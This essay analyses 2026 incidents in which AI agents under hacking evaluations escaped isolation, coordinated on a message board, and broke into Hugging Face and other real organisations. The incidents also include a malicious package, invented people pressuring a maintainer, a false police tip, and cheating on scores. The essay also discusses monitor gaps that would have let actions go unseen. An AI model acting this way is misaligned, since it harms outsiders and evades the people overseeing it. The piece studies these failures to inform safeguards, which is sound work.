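The best-documented case, described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), began as a test. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have. In July the agents got onto the internet, exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers. They took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An unreleased research model did most of this.

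OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, says in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI says this effort was pointless because its own scoring program did not make the check the agents were trying to pass. Some agents read the board and refused to take part.

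OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The search missed a batch of transcripts, and SecurityWeek (2026) reports that Anthropic later found a fourth break-in there, from January.

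The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident of its own in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

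In September OpenAI apologised because one of its agents had hacked an Australian health data portal, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). In October Anthropic revealed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not explicitly forbidden it to fill in forms. The police say their system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it.

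### Three reference classes

The agent incidents belong to at least three classes: tests of agents' hacking skills, all work by agents with internet access, and all use of these models. The published figures allow a rough rate for some of them:

| Class | Runs with a failure | All runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in AISI's July test | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| All seven models in AISI's July test | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
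| Anthropic's hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All the transcripts that Anthropic scanned | At least 7 | 481 million | About 1 in 70 million |

The last total comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The highest rate in the table is about 14 million times the lowest, so someone could use the same summer's events to argue that agents are reckless or that they are almost perfectly behaved.

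Most of this gap comes from differences in exposure. An agent with no route to the internet cannot attack anyone outside the test, even if it is inclined to. Unless we know how many of the 481 million transcripts gave a model the opportunity, we cannot use the bottom row to predict what a model will do when it has one. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are closer to the right denominator. Claude could have reached the internet in those runs, though some may have offered no easy way to do it.

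Different definitions explain some of the remaining difference between the two rates. Anthropic counted cases in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, whereas AISI counted any unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations. The most serious attempts in AISI's test didn't succeed, so the test may have contained no cases that met Anthropic's definition. If there were none in 122 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.5%, which is compatible with Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500. The two records therefore don't contradict each other, although AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's.

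The best reference class depends on the decision. A laboratory planning to test an unreleased model without safeguards should look at AISI's runs. A company that wants an agent to sort its invoices should look at the record of ordinary use, but these reports give no usable failure rate for it. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a smaller failure at work, in which a coding assistant sent a company's passwords to an external AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks. That report relies on a firm that sells security products, and a leak during an assigned task is a different kind of failure from an attack on a stranger.

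All of these counts are probably too low. Anthropic's total rose from three break-ins to four within six weeks, and the false police tip came to light only after that. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but it gives no source, so the figure isn't reliable enough to use in calculating a rate.

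Disclosure is also slow. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the security company Manifold has listed 59 public incidents, with a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and the announcement. If that delay still holds, at least half of the incidents since mid-September would still be unannounced in late November. A low number of announcements in autumn is therefore poor evidence that the agents have improved.

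### What AISI's 8.2% means

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, a 95% interval would stretch from about 4.5% to 14.4%. But AISI tested seven models, and its report implies that they behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–15% |
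| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions, the chance of a split this uneven against Mythos 5 would be only about 2%. The 8.2% therefore depends partly on how often AISI ran each model. The figure would have been about 3.4% if all seven models had been run equally often, and it was 21% for Mythos 5 alone. A forecaster interested in a particular model should use that model's row, even though its interval is wide.

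The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had made, and later agents found and used them. So one agent's decision could cause failures in several runs. If the 122 runs contained as much information as 60 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 3.5–18%. The 2% chance would also rise, so the difference between the two models is less certain than it appears from the table.

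AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. To measure how much its own safeguards matter, OpenAI later built a test of whether models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. The same hundredfold drop in AISI's test would reduce 8.2% to about 1 in 1,200. It is very uncertain whether the result carries over, since OpenAI was measuring its own products on a different test and wrote only that the rate "can" drop that far. Even then, a firm that set a million tasks of this kind would expect about 800 unsanctioned actions.

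The choice of tasks matters about as much as the safeguards. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before July. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. Similarly, in a number of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made it seem that the agent could solve the task only by exceeding its scope. Some agents misbehaved without that mistake, so it explains only part of the rate of misbehaviour.

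An invented example shows how strongly the share of impossible tasks can affect a test result. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority on 20% of impossible tasks and 0.4% of the rest. On a test like ExploitGym, where 22% of the tasks may be impossible, it would exceed its authority in about 4.7% of runs. In an office where 1% of tasks are impossible, the rate would be about 0.6%. Each figure is accurate for its own workload. An employer could get a better forecast by estimating how often its own staff assign agents impossible tasks.

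AISI's result shows that a current model sometimes attacks real people when given a hard task, open internet access and no filters, and that this isn't extremely rare. The result doesn't give a rate for any other setting, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

### The warnings before July

Near misses also preceded the Hugging Face attack. By OpenAI's account, an agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this at the end of May, but the people who later handled the security response didn't know about the message board or didn't understand its importance. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal software service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signals and failed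 to act on them.

These observations predate the attack, so they help California's case that it was "entirely foreseeable". They show that somebody at OpenAI had seen agents communicate and reach the internet against the rules, but not that anybody expected those agents to attack another company.

OpenAI's first repair closed particular holes but left the agents just as inclined to look for others. After the outage, its security team blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board and had reached the internet again. Anyone who had stopped counting the earlier failures after the rebuild would have been proved wrong within days.

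We can't learn much about these early warnings from the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack, but not the months of near misses before it or most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

### Were the tests just badly set up?

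Anthropic argues that its first three incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. It had told Claude that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, it did have internet access. A model told to break into a fictional company may reasonably treat a real one it comes across as part of the exercise. Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

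This explains how the models reached real systems, but it explains less well what they did once there were signs that the systems were real. In all four runs involving one company, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the target was real and continued the attack anyway. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its malicious package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar said 2026. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour.

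The other incidents weaken the explanation further. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, and Mythos 5 still targeted real people. OpenAI's agents broke through several barriers rather than using access that had been left open. OpenAI lists four patterns in the agents' own behaviour that contributed: cheating to raise their scores, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. In one of OpenAI's training runs, the cheating and unauthorised communication became more common as training went on.

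The dispute is easier to follow if we split the risk into parts:

*chance of an incident* = *chance that a way out exists* × *chance that the agent takes it* × *chance that nothing stops it*

Better configuration reduces only the first factor. If a developer halves it, but a more capable model is twice as likely to take the remaining ways out, the risk is unchanged. The first factor has also been hard to reduce. In September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, when everyone at OpenAI was presumably watching for a repeat, one of its research models gained limited internet access through another configuration error. Misconfigured tests do explain several of these failures, but developers will misconfigure tests again, so the explanation lowers the forecast only a little.

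### Are the newer models better?

Anthropic offers some evidence that they are. Of the three models in its July report, the oldest recognised that its target was real and carried on, Mythos 5 considered that possibility but reasoned its way to rejecting it, and the newest, a research prototype, stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into this. If exactly one of three models stops and age makes no difference, there is still a one in three chance that it will be the newest. The three also faced different situations, and the prototype stopped only after breaking into a company's application.

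AISI produced better evidence by running two OpenAI models through the same simulation, with the filters off and no real targets. The Next Web reported the results in September, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. In 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

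The rate of completed attacks depends on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. If both models tried in a third of their runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19% of its attempts while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 88%, the results would be almost the same as those AISI found. In that case the newer model would be more competent than the older one but no worse behaved. The distinction matters to researchers who want to know whether safety training is working, but not to the owner of the software, who suffers 4.6 times as many completed attacks either way.

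Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This counts against the claim that successors improve by default. It also counts in OpenAI's favour as a builder, because the company tested for the right failure and gave up a launch over the result. Critics who want developers to hold back unsafe models cannot consistently treat this decision as proof of recklessness.

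A study that Anthropic published in August is more hopeful. Automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they were aimed at. If developers can repair faults quickly once they find them, a new model's faults matter less. But ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and mitigating a fault doesn't necessarily remove it. The study also started from known failures, while the agents in July used flaws that OpenAI didn't know it had.

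On this record, it would be hard to defend 90% confidence that the next agent will be no worse than the last one under the same conditions. The direct comparison is evidence against that claim, and the evidence for it consists of one prototype and ten repairs.

### What the pauses achieved

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later also paused some of its riskier training, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI interrupted the training of its latest models in August, and again after the September escape. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October.

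During those 11 days, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its training environments and blocked their internet access, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It then set teams of agents to break out. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could use trivially while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to use or that the monitors would detect.

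The monitors are software that reads an agent's written reasoning and raises an alarm. They were not running on the tests in July. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had tuned its monitors for its review to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the current system includes those changes, the comparison overstates its ability, and it may do worse against a new kind of attack.

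The Straits Times reports that on 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood, described several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

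### What each side concluded

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and wrote that capabilities may need pacing while safeguards catch up. One of the outside investigators agreed on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but added that it "might be the last one we get". Later agents may hide their faults better. So far they have hidden them poorly, leaving notes in the open, knocking out the service they were using, and writing down their doubts before ignoring them.

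METR wants independent inquiries into the root causes of incidents and into whether the developer's planned remedies would address them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Fewer than a quarter of the incidents on Manifold's list came with a full account of the cause, which suggests that such inquiries are needed.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the pace and matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President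 Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

The incidents can't settle the argument between them, because a list of break-ins doesn't show how much risk a general slowdown would remove or what its downsides would be. Zuckerberg's position is consistent with everything that happened in July if each company can be relied on to stop when its own tests go badly. OpenAI did stop in September, but when it stopped in early July, it restarted after three days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

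### The caution that the record supports

The record gives little reason to stop ordinary use of released agents. The best-documented break-ins happened in tests with the safeguards off, and OpenAI's measurements suggest that safeguards make a large difference. The Australian portal incident is a reason to keep watching released agents, and companies should find out how often their own agents exceed their instructions. The record also provides no probability for a permanent loss of control. People noticed these agents, stopped them and repaired most of the damage.

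The 2026 incidents do support strict limits on what a new model can reach during testing, because a developer cannot demonstrate the model's good behaviour well enough to rely on it. If a regulator required a developer to show that a model takes unsanctioned actions in fewer than 1% of hard test runs, that would take about 300 clean runs on varied tasks, which is easy enough. But Anthropic's first search alone covered 141,006 runs, and a 1% rate would produce about 1,400 unsanctioned actions across that many. To expect fewer than one, the developer would need a rate below 1 in 141,000, and showing that would take more than 420,000 clean runs. The developer therefore needs a barrier that works even when the model misbehaves, such as a test environment with no internet connection, together with live monitoring and somebody on duty who can stop the run.

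AISI drew much the same lesson. It now requires a positive reason for giving an agent internet access in such tests, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. These measures make the tests somewhat less realistic, since a real attacker would have internet access. Giving up the tests would be a much greater loss, because they are how anyone found out about these tendencies.

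The record also supports pausing whenever an agent gets through the barrier, and deciding when to restart based on evidence instead of a fixed date. Before restarting, the developer should repeat the test that failed, add tasks that have no solution, compare the new model with the old one under identical conditions, and have outsiders check the repairs. OpenAI restarted too soon by that last standard, because METR and Redwood had still not verified its fixes three weeks after it resumed training.
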